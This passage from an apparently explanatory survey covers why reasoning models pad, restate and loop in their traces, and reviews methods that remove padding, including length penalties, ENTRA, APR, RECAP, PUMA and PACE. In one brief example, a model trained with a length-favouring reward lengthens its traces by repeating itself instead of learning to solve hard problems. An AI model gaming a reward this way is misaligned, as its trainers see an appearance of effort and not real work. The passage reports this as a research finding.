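Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the prediction. The other three produced many more perfect lists than expected because their errors were concentrated in a few bad runs. When DeepSeek-R1 70B failed to produce a perfect list, nearly half the numbers were missing or wrong on average. For models like these, the calculation for 24 copies overstates how many traces contain an error, although each affected trace contains more errors.

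Assuming that errors are independent works better for some other tasks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that treating certain carrying errors in long additions as independent random events often matched the observed mistakes, though not for every model.

Longer lists caused a different kind of failure. With 300 numbers, none of the 11 models produced a perfect list, and 45% of the attempts contained none of the numbers. Even gpt-oss-120b, which had copied every list of 100 perfectly, averaged 74%. A small, constant error rate per number can't explain these results. Haque and colleagues could not rule out that some outputs had hit a length limit.

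#### Misread conditions

A restatement can also change a problem's meaning even when it copies the numbers correctly. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) tested models on puzzles about knights, who tell the truth, and knaves, who lie. Smaller models such as LLaMA-2-7B often misreported what the characters had said. In one example, Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. The restatement instead has Bluey saying that Pinky and Greeny are both knaves, so all later reasoning is based on a different puzzle.

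*Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counted 185 errors in understanding the problem and 230 in logic and reasoning. The first group included 53 ignored conditions, 31 invented ones and 27 misinterpreted ones. Careless restatement could have introduced some of the invented conditions, and accurate restatement might have kept a model from ignoring others, but the counts don't show which errors began in a restatement.

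*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) found that models generally copied probabilities from the question more accurately after reinforcement learning. A language model counted the copying errors, and it agreed with a human check in 25 of 30 cases.

### Longer context

Every restatement makes the context longer, and models often do worse with more text even when it contains nothing misleading. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, on true-or-false questions that depended on two facts, each in its own paragraph. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% when irrelevant text lengthened the prompts from about 250 tokens to 3,000.

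In another version, the padding was only exact copies of the two relevant paragraphs, about a dozen of each at 3,000 tokens. The models had no irrelevant text to search through or be distracted by, but accuracy still fell for all five. It fell less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than it did with irrelevant padding.

The benefits of repeating a prompt described earlier came from one or a few copies, so they are consistent with this. Newer models may also tolerate more repetition, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Greenblatt's tests with up to forty copies of a problem.

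Meaningless filler can also cause errors. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that accuracy tended to fall as more filler was added, and that it dropped sharply beyond 64 tokens for one kind of filler. The exception was a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, which kept improving up to 256 tokens.

#### Length without distraction

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of length from that of distraction. They put padding between the facts of a problem and its question, then blocked the model's attention to the padding. The model could draw only on the relevant text, but the facts and the question were still as far apart as if it could see the padding. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

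| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | 3,750 hidden tokens | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 86.1% | −1.7 | −19.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adding 3 of 50 listed values | 97.0% | −11.0 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 64.5% | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-7B, adding 3 of 50 listed values | 66.0% | −5.0 | −34.0 |

Distance alone can therefore lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the loss was small at 3,750 tokens, more than twice the length of an average R1 trace on those problems. A few extra restatements would add far fewer tokens. The larger models of the time were also less sensitive. With 30,000 spaces as padding, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2.

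Restating the facts can improve accuracy if the copy replaces the long text. Du and colleagues had Mistral-7B copy out the relevant facts from a prompt with 26,250 tokens of padding, then gave it a new prompt containing only the copied facts and the question. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. In a reasoning trace, the old text normally stays in the context, so a restatement brings the facts closer to the next step but makes the context longer.

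#### Newer models

Long contexts still reduced many models' accuracy in 2026. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested four models on logical questions with different amounts of context. On the simplest questions, accuracy fell from 99% at a median of 133 tokens to 86% at 2,604 tokens. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) found that irrelevant text lowered accuracy much more when a question required combining several facts than when the answer was a single passage. Larger models were more accurate overall but still did worse with longer contexts.

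Longer reasoning helps to some extent. On *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from material in the prompt, every model did worse as the material got longer, at every level of reasoning effort. But high effort's advantage over low effort grew with length. The longer material was probably harder in itself, so length may not explain the whole decline.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, kept the problems the same and put long extracts from Shakespeare's plays in front of them. These are the results on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

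| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

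The models mostly cut back on checking. In traces from Qwen3-32B on easier problems, the part before the first candidate answer was 12% shorter than usual, and the part after it was 36% shorter. The models did not seem confused by the plays, which they mentioned briefly in their traces and dismissed.

To test whether the extra text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that were almost finished, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no extra text in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of extra text. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

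In all these experiments, the extra text was in the prompt. A model might respond differently to text it has written itself, and nobody in these studies added restatements to a trace while keeping everything else the same. Restating the question also takes up only a few percent of R1's traces on competition problems, so the added length alone is unlikely to cause many errors.

### Repeating a mistake

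A model can become more confident in a mistake by repeating it. As a made-up example, suppose a model gives a 20% probability to the wrong answer, 18 rolls, and treats each statement of that answer as evidence that multiplies the odds by five. The odds start at 1 to 4. After one statement the probability is 56%, after two it is 86%, and after three it is 97%. If the second and third statements only copy the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should have stayed at 56%.

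Sinha and colleagues tested how a model's past errors affect its later accuracy. They gave the model a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and gave the new total without writing out any reasoning. If the chance of a correct turn is always p, the chance of t correct turns in a row is pᵗ, and it falls to a chosen level s after

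t = ln(s) / ln(p)

turns. A model that is right 99% of the time would therefore have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without an error. Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Their accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because of the length of the conversation or the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which shows that length had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

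Large models from 2025, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but they too did worse as the share of errors in that history rose. Greater size therefore reduced the effect of length but did not prevent self-conditioning. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully prevent it either, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped.

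Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing a pattern toward getting the right answer. Another possible reason is that the software had removed the reasoning from previous turns, and the new traces didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

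This result may not apply to errors inside a single trace, because those stay in the context while the model reasons. The wrong answers in the experiment were also new totals, not repetitions of one false statement, so the experiment shows that a history of errors can cause more errors, but not how much harm restating the same error does.

### Running out of tokens

Repetition can cause a wrong result even when the reasoning is correct, because it uses up tokens. Developers and users usually limit how many tokens a model can write, and a model that reaches the limit before giving its final answer fails the problem.

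Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, measured this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The model attempted each problem 16 times. They then took the traces that hit the limit and looked for the correct answer in them:

| Problem set | Attempts | Cut off | Cut-off traces with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 480 | 351 | 11.4% |
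| AIME 2025 | 480 | 329 | 9.4% |
| AMC | 1,328 | 564 | 41.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8,000 | 525 | 30.7% |

The four percentages average 23.2%. In those traces, an average of 60.9% of the text, or about 5,000 tokens, came after the correct answer first appeared. Chang and colleagues attribute these failures to repeated checking. On MATH-500, the first complete answer in this model's traces matched its final answer in 95.8% of cases, so most of the cut-off traces that had reached the right answer would probably have kept it.

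The average leaves out two problem sets in which none of the cut-off traces contained the correct answer. Counting them as zero would lower the average to 15.5%. Some matches may also be accidental, since a short answer such as 2 can appear in a calculation for other reasons.

Even without these corrections, most of the cut-off traces had not reached the right answer. The affected traces make up about 17.5% of all attempts on AMC but only 2% on MATH-500, and repetition lowered accuracy by at most these amounts. The loss also depends on the token limit, since many of these traces might have finished with a limit well above 8,192 tokens.

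### Loops

In the worst case, the model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. This old problem in language models had become less severe as training data improved and models grew, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training data contain many examples of backtracking and checking.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. They counted a trace as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Each model attempted each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the software picks the next token. If the model gives a token the probability p, its probability at temperature T is

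p^(1/T) / (sum of the same expression for all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at 0 the software always picks it.

All nine models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models generally looped more. At a temperature of 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen series looped in 76% of its traces, and the 32-billion-parameter model looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its traces, but QwQ-32B, which generated the traces it was trained on, looped in only 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned perfectly from QwQ-32B, it would have looped no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to imperfect learning.

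Most of the models also looped more often on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13% on the easiest third.

#### Two ways into a loop

One cause is that repeating something is easier than finding the next step. In an AIME problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the pairings correctly, then kept explaining that each word was a sorted pair until it was only repeating one statement. When QwQ-32B continued the reasoning from just before the loop, it made progress.

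Suppose the training traces restate a fact 30% of the time and take the correct next step 70% of the time. If a model can't tell which of five steps is correct, it spreads the 70% evenly and gives each one 14%. Restating is now the most likely choice, although the training traces usually moved on. The temperature determines how often the model makes that choice:

| Temperature | Chance of restating | Chance of each possible next step |
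|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Pipis and colleagues showed this with small models trained to find a route through a network. The route led from a start point to a junction with five branches, only one of which reached the goal. In the training examples, each move had a 30% chance of returning to the start. At temperature 0, the models kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, worse than the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random.

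The second cause is repeating the same mistake. In an AIME problem about numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B was moving forward, unlike in the first example, but it made an error that led to a contradiction, started again, and made the same error several more times.

This also happened in a version of the network where the training examples were split evenly among the five branches. The trained model still slightly favored some branches, and its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At a temperature of 0, it kept trying the same branches and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested.

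Raising the temperature works well when the model's preferences are only slightly wrong, as in that case, but less well when the model can't identify the correct step. In a version of the first task whose training examples also explored wrong branches, a temperature of 1 raised accuracy to 72%, but the routes averaged 67.4 moves, compared with 24.6 for a model that had learned perfectly. OpenThinker3 also wrote longer traces than QwQ-32B at high temperatures, even when it no longer looped. Pipis and colleagues therefore call raising the temperature a stopgap.

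#### What keeps a loop going

Each time a model repeats a sentence, it usually becomes more likely to repeat it again. If the chance stayed at 50%, the model would repeat the sentence another twenty times in about one in a million attempts, but at 99% it would do so 82% of the time.

Pipis and colleagues saw this growing confidence in real traces. They also produced it in their network task by training the model on data in which one example in a thousand was a route that went back and forth forever. These examples hardly affected the model's first moves. But once it had gone back to the start several times, its route looked like one of the looping examples, and the probability of going back again rose towards 1.

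In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found a possible mechanism for looping in the attention weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The model gave most of its attention to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent 128, a pattern they call V-shaped. During a loop, the recent text fills up with copies of the same passage, and the model draws mainly on those copies, which makes another copy more likely. Duan and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention weights would stop the loop, so the pattern may be partly a result of looping.

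Repetition also makes it harder for a model to track its position in a text. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to copy long strings of letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but when strings contained long runs of one letter, they sometimes wrote far too much or stopped early. A model can copy text by matching the last few characters of its output to the original and writing the character that comes next. This doesn't work in a run of identical letters because every position looks the same.

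Guo and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of simplified models that round their calculations and have limited information about position. After a long enough run of one token, adding another leaves the model's predictions exactly the same, so if the model has just repeated the token, it will keep repeating it until it runs out of room. The proof doesn't cover RoPE, the positional method most widely used in current models, but in their experiments small models with RoPE also failed on long runs.

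#### Loops in numbers and in sentences

To study loops across more models, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to cause them. Three of its seven tasks involve long calculations, such as finding square roots to many decimal places. The other four are logical paradoxes, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The instructions tell the model to write out every step. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. These are the shares of responses with loops for some of the reasoning models:

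| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | All loops | All loops on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
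| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

Models can loop often on unfavourable tasks, as the high rates on LoopBench show. Loops were much rarer on AIME 2025, where each of the 30 responses accounts for 3.3 percentage points of the loop rate.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' results. Separating statement loops from numerical loops removes much of the conflict. In both open model families in the table, larger models had fewer statement loops. Numerical loops became more common with size in Qwen3 and showed no clear trend in the other family. Pipis and colleagues' examples were loops in sentences, so size may help mainly with those.

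Statement loops were also the kind most closely associated with reasoning training. Qwen3-8B had them in 10.4% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for the version without that training, while the rates of numerical loops were similar (18.9% and 20.6%). Long calculations can produce repeating digits in any model, and sometimes the repetition is correct, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7.

#### Detecting a loop early

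Statement loops usually begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal representations and found that traces often started cycling through the same few groups while the wording still varied. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the verbatim repetition began. Typically, a model can't find a solution, keeps trying, and eventually repeats the same attempt word for word.

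They used this to predict loops. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher if the model's internal state resembles a loop. The scores vary a lot from one sentence to the next, so a running sum combines them:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal traces. A single high score raises the sum only briefly, while a series of high scores makes it climb. With r = 0.5, for example, the scores 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 1.5 and 1.5 give sums of 0, 1.0, 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6. The system raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences.

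On eight open models, this method detected 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording started to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal traces.

The test used roughly equal numbers of looping and normal traces, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the system caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal traces. If 6.7% of traces looped, as on AIME 2025, and these rates stayed the same, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. Stopping the model at every alarm would then interrupt more than four normal traces for each loop caught.

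## Why do models write padding, and what happens when it is removed?

Reasoning models write padding mainly because of how developers train them, even though it uses up tokens and can cause errors. Researchers have tried to remove it by changing the training data or the reward, by stopping generation early, and by editing finished traces. The effect on accuracy depends largely on whether the deleted text came before or after the answer.

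### A reward that ignores length

Developers train many reasoning models with a reward that depends only on the final answer, however long the trace is. Zhai and colleagues argue that this makes overlong traces inevitable. In their simplified picture, solving a problem takes K successful moves, and at each step a model does one of three things:

- It attempts a move, which succeeds with probability p.
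- It idles, writing something that makes no progress, such as a reformulation.
- It stops and answers.

The reward is 1 if the model has made at least K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal. The proof changes any such strategy so that, whenever the model would have stopped too early, it keeps attempting moves until it has K successes. The changed strategy always succeeds, so it earns more reward than the original.

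The proof has a gap. A model with access to its own progress can stop at the K-th success, which takes K / p attempts on average, or six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. The changed strategy in the proof can stop in the same way, so it has a finite average length and earns the full reward, which contradicts the theorem.

The theorem does hold for a model that can't tell whether its attempts have worked. If one success is enough, the chance of having succeeded after n attempts is

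1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5, this is 98.4% after six attempts and 99.2% after seven. It never reaches 100%, so another attempt always helps a little. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since they can judge their own work, but imperfectly.

A weaker claim holds in both cases. Once a model has what it needs to answer, writing more text does not lower its reward, so the reward does not penalise or favour padding. Even this claim assumes that later text never undoes earlier progress and that there is no token limit. Both assumptions are false in practice, as cut-off traces show.

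The argument also explains length better than it explains restatement. The extra steps in the proof are new attempts, while a restatement counts as an idle step and never raises the reward. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.01. The model that can't see its progress would stop after six attempts, because a seventh would add only 0.008 to its chance of success. It would drop idle steps immediately. Zhai and colleagues recommend this kind of length penalty, but real restatements sometimes help, and the penalty could remove those too.

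### Length bias and old habits

The training method can also favour long traces. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, has a model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the standard formula, the push on each token is the advantage divided by the number of tokens in the attempt, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token than short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.002 in a 500-token trace but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu et al., 2025) identified this bias and found that removing the division made wrong answers shorter without hurting performance.

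In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Edward Yeo and colleagues penalised short wrong answers more than long wrong ones to encourage a model to keep working on hard problems. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its traces on those problems by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The researchers added a penalty for repeated word sequences to counter this.

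Ordinary rewards also don't distinguish useless steps from useful ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* that GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. When the rolls trace ends in the right answer, "So six rolls remain" gets as much credit as the division that produced the six.

This suggests that training may preserve habits that no longer serve a purpose. A model might restate questions because people do so in the texts it learned from, or because restating helped earlier in training, when the model was weaker. Once restatement stops affecting the answer, it is equally common in right and wrong attempts, so the updates that reinforce it and those that discourage it roughly cancel. GRPO often includes a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, which would also help preserve the habit. Smaller models trained to imitate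 the model's reasoning traces then pick it up.

Zhai and colleagues cite studies that fit this hypothesis. In those studies, reflective habits came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning amplified existing behaviour. A direct test would be to delete restatements at several stages of training and check whether the deletions do less harm as the model improves.

### Changing the training data

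If models learn padding by imitation, cleaner examples might prevent it. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, studied this with a task in which they controlled every step. They trained small models from scratch to find the cheapest route through a network with up to seven layers of points and a cost on every link. Each step of a trace gave a partial route and its total cost. All the training traces were correct, but they differed in order and repetition:

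| Training traces | Average steps | Accuracy on new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer by layer, the most efficient order | 33 | Baseline |
| Random order | 43 | Lower |
| One route followed as far as possible, then backtracking | 58 | Higher |
| Layer by layer, with each step written twice in a row | 65 | Slightly lower |
| Layer by layer, with steps repeated at random | 65 | Much lower when the model always picks the likeliest token |

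The model trained on backtracking traces did best, even though those traces were about 75% longer than the efficient ones. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so its training data covered about a third fewer networks than that of the model trained on efficient traces. Alberghi and colleagues found that the backtracking model predicted its next token with more confidence, probably because each step usually continued the route from the previous step.

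When these inefficient traces return to a point, they do so with a better route to it, which is new information rather than restatement. Writing every step twice made the traces even longer without adding information, and accuracy fell slightly. Some of that loss may come from training on fewer networks, but the backtracking model had a similar handicap and still improved, so length alone can't explain its advantage.

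Training on traces with random repetition caused loops. In these traces, a finished step had a 50% chance of not counting, so the trace had to repeat it later. A model trained on them found the best route 18% of the time at temperature 0, with traces averaging 231 steps, and 81% of the time at temperature 1, with traces averaging 74 steps. Pipis and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their network task.

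These models had only 28.5 million parameters and wrote in an artificial language. The closest evidence for ordinary reasoning traces comes from Min and colleagues, who trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on traces that their early-stopping system had shortened. Average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and the science test GPQA-Diamond rose from 63.0% to 66.9%, and the model used 19.3% fewer tokens. Training on full traces lowered accuracy to 61.4% and made the output 32.5% longer. The benefit of shortening depended on where the traces were cut, since accuracy fell to 54.1% when they chose the stopping points from fixed intervals instead.

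### Changing the reward

Reinforcement learning can discourage padding directly if the reward function can detect it. Three methods from 2026 detect padding using repeated words, the position of the answer, or the links between steps.

#### ENTRA: repeated words

Cai, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ENTRA*, reward varied wording. They first score each token by how confidently the model predicted it and how much attention later tokens pay to it. They set aside the top 20% as important, so that the reward doesn't discourage a model from reusing key numbers. For the rest, they calculate

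reward = entropy of the token frequencies / log(number of tokens)

If we ignore the filter, the sentence "six rolls remain" scores 1 because its three words are all different. It scores log 3 / log 6 = 0.61 when written twice and 0.5 when written three times. A paraphrase with new words would lower the score much less. Long texts also reuse common words such as "the", so the formula partly penalizes length in general. As printed, it has no term for a correct answer.

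With Qwen3-8B, ENTRA shortened traces by 38% on average over three English test sets, and accuracy rose by about half a point. With Qwen3-4B, it shortened them by 40% and accuracy fell by half a point. Training the 8B model on the shortest of eight traces it had written for each problem shortened its traces by only 6%.

#### APR: text after the answer

The method from Chang and colleagues, APR, penalises only what comes after the model's final answer first appears in the trace. A program looks for a sentence that contains the answer and either has a concluding word or comes just before a check. A wrong answer earns 0. A correct one earns

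reward = 1 − β × number of tokens after that sentence

At the start of training, this tail averaged about 1,400 tokens. A correct trace with a tail of that length gets a reward of 0.72 when β = 0.0002 and 0.30 when β = 0.0005. For the 1.5B model, the higher β shortened traces a little more but gave lower accuracy.

APR roughly halved the length of traces, and on some problem sets accuracy rose sharply. Much of that rise probably came from shorter traces being less likely to hit the 8,192-token limit. On AMC, about 17.5% of the original 1.5B model's attempts had found the right answer but hit the limit, and accuracy rose by 18.1 points after training. On AIME 2024, 8.3% of attempts had failed this way, and accuracy rose by 9.8 points. On MATH-500, where only 2% had, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Part of the gain could also come from practice, since the model trained on about 33,000 problems.

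Targeting the tail may not be necessary either. DLER, which limits the length of the whole trace, produced a more accurate 1.5B model in the same comparison, with nearly the same reduction in tokens.

#### RECAP: links between steps

Zhou and colleagues try to find useless steps anywhere in a trace. Their method, RECAP, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the links between steps. A link is "support" if the later step needs the earlier one, "context" if the earlier one only helps, and "restatement" if the later step repeats the earlier one. RECAP gives the final answer a credit of 1 and passes that credit back along the links, with the most going through support links, less through context links and none through restatement links. It then adjusts each step's credit by the step's information gain towards the correct answer, the measure described earlier.

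In the rolls trace, the answer should pass its credit to the division in step 3, which passes it on to the fraction in step 2. Step 4 gets no credit if no later step uses it. But if the labelling model links the answer to step 4, the credit stops there, because the link from step 3 to step 4 is a restatement. The opening restatement can keep its credit, since it repeats the question rather than an earlier step, and later steps may use it.

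Training then combines a step's relative score w with the ordinary advantage of the trace:

step's advantage = (1 − β + β × w) × trace's advantage

In the component tests, β was 0.3, so a step with no credit in a correct trace would still get 70% of the usual reinforcement. RECAP reinforces restatement less but does not penalize it.

RECAP raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.4% with ordinary GRPO to 87.7%, and cut traces from 354 to 246 tokens. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.2% and length fell from 641 to 524 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the credit among the steps of each trace, the traces became just as short, but average accuracy over four test sets fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. The links seem to matter more for keeping the right steps than for shortening the traces.

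Most of the saving came from writing fewer equations. Their number fell by about a quarter during training, while the number of tokens per equation hardly changed. Steps that led nowhere made up 20 to 25% of the trace after ordinary GRPO and 5 to 6% after RECAP. Many of these steps were probably abandoned attempts, so the results don't show how much restatement RECAP removed.

These are some of the results for all three methods, compared with the models before training:

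| Method and model | Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTRA, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 94.2% | 95.1% | −43% |
| ENTRA, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 94.6% | 94.8% | −34% |
| ENTRA, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 93.2% | −38% |
| APR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 85.1% | 84.7% | −51% |
| APR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 19.2% | 29.0% | −48% |
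| APR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 86.7% | 90.3% | −54% |
| RECAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 87.4% | 92.1% | +29% |
| RECAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 84.7% | 87.4% | −39% |
| RECAP, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 43.8% | 44.2% | −26% |

The comparison between methods is rough because each group used its own settings. On GSM8K, RECAP made the DeepSeek model's already short traces longer and more accurate, so removing padding does not always shorten traces.

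### Stopping when steps cease to be new

Early stopping ends the trace sooner without changing the model. The simplest rules stop as soon as an answer repeats, but they reduce accuracy substantially. When Zhai and colleagues tried the repeated-number rule described earlier, it more than halved R1's accuracy. Min and colleagues tested a published method that stops when consecutive trial answers agree, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy over five test sets from 58.0% to 35.1%.

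Their own system, PUMA, requires two kinds of evidence, that the reasoning has stopped producing new content and that the answer is stable:

1. A small model compares each step with the one before it and flags the step if the two are too similar.
2. At a flagged step, the system makes the reasoning model give a trial answer and measures its confidence, which must be above 0.98.
3. At the next flagged step, it asks again. If the answer is the same and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03, the trace ends.
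4. If a long trace keeps producing redundant steps without passing these checks, a fallback called the loop breaker can end it with a confidence of only 0.8.

Across five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average and preserved accuracy overall. Removing its parts one at a time from the 7B model's setup shows what each contributes:

| Setup | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 58.0% | 0% |
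| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| Without the check for redundant steps | 56.1% | 46.0% |
| Without the comparison of answers | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Without the confidence threshold | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Without the loop breaker | 59.2% | 22.6% |

The confidence threshold matters most for accuracy, so a repetitive step alone is not enough evidence that a model has finished. The check for new content also helps, because without it the system prompts the model for a trial answer at every step and sometimes stops while the model is still working.

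The apparent accuracy gain over full traces is fragile because it comes entirely from AIME 2024 and 2025, which have 30 problems each but count as much in the average as the larger sets. On OlympiadBench, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 55.6%, and on MATH-500 from 90.0% to 89.6%. PUMA is therefore better described as saving tokens with little or no loss of accuracy than as improving reasoning.

### Editing finished traces

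Finally, padding can be removed after the model has finished writing. Lee and Yu's PACE does this using the CAID rules described earlier. It deletes some steps and has a language model condense others and merge them with the text before them. It merges a step only if the step is close enough in meaning to the existing text and that text is not already too dense.

Lee and Yu check whether a shortened trace is missing anything important by removing the line with the final result and having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct work out the answer from the rest. PACE removed 31 to 53% of tokens across GSM8K, StrategyQA and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and they report little loss of accuracy.

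Condensing matters because deleting steps outright can reduce accuracy. In the GSM8K test described earlier, accuracy fell below that of the full traces when Lee and Yu also deleted the steps that barely changed the overall meaning.

PACE doesn't save compute on the original answer, since the model has already written the full trace and a second model then has to edit it. The shortened traces could still be useful as training examples. As with other deletion tests, one weakness is that a late step may still state the answer after the result line is removed. Lee and Yu found that PACE kept accuracy at much higher rates of compression than random deletion did, so its choice of steps matters.

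### Before and after the first correct answer

Most of these methods treat all padding alike or look for it in only one place. Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, divide each trace at the first sentence that states the correct answer. They call repetition before that point internal redundancy and everything after it external redundancy. In the rolls trace, the division comes after step 3, so the opening restatement may count as internal redundancy, while steps 4 and 5 are external.

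The external measure is the share of the trace after the dividing line:

external redundancy = 1 − tokens up to the first correct answer / all tokens

For the internal measure, they slide a window along the first part of the trace and average the cosine similarity between neighbouring windows. Passages that go over the same ground score high. A correct trace then earns

reward = (1 − external redundancy) × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−20 × (internal redundancy − 0.7))))

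The second factor barely reduces the reward when a trace's similarity is well below 0.7, but it falls steeply around that value. On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started with average scores of 0.552 for external redundancy and 0.775 for internal redundancy. A correct trace with these scores would get a reward of only 0.08. After training, the averages were 0.079 and 0.510, which would give a correct trace a reward of about 0.90.

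With both penalties, traces became about 40% shorter on average:

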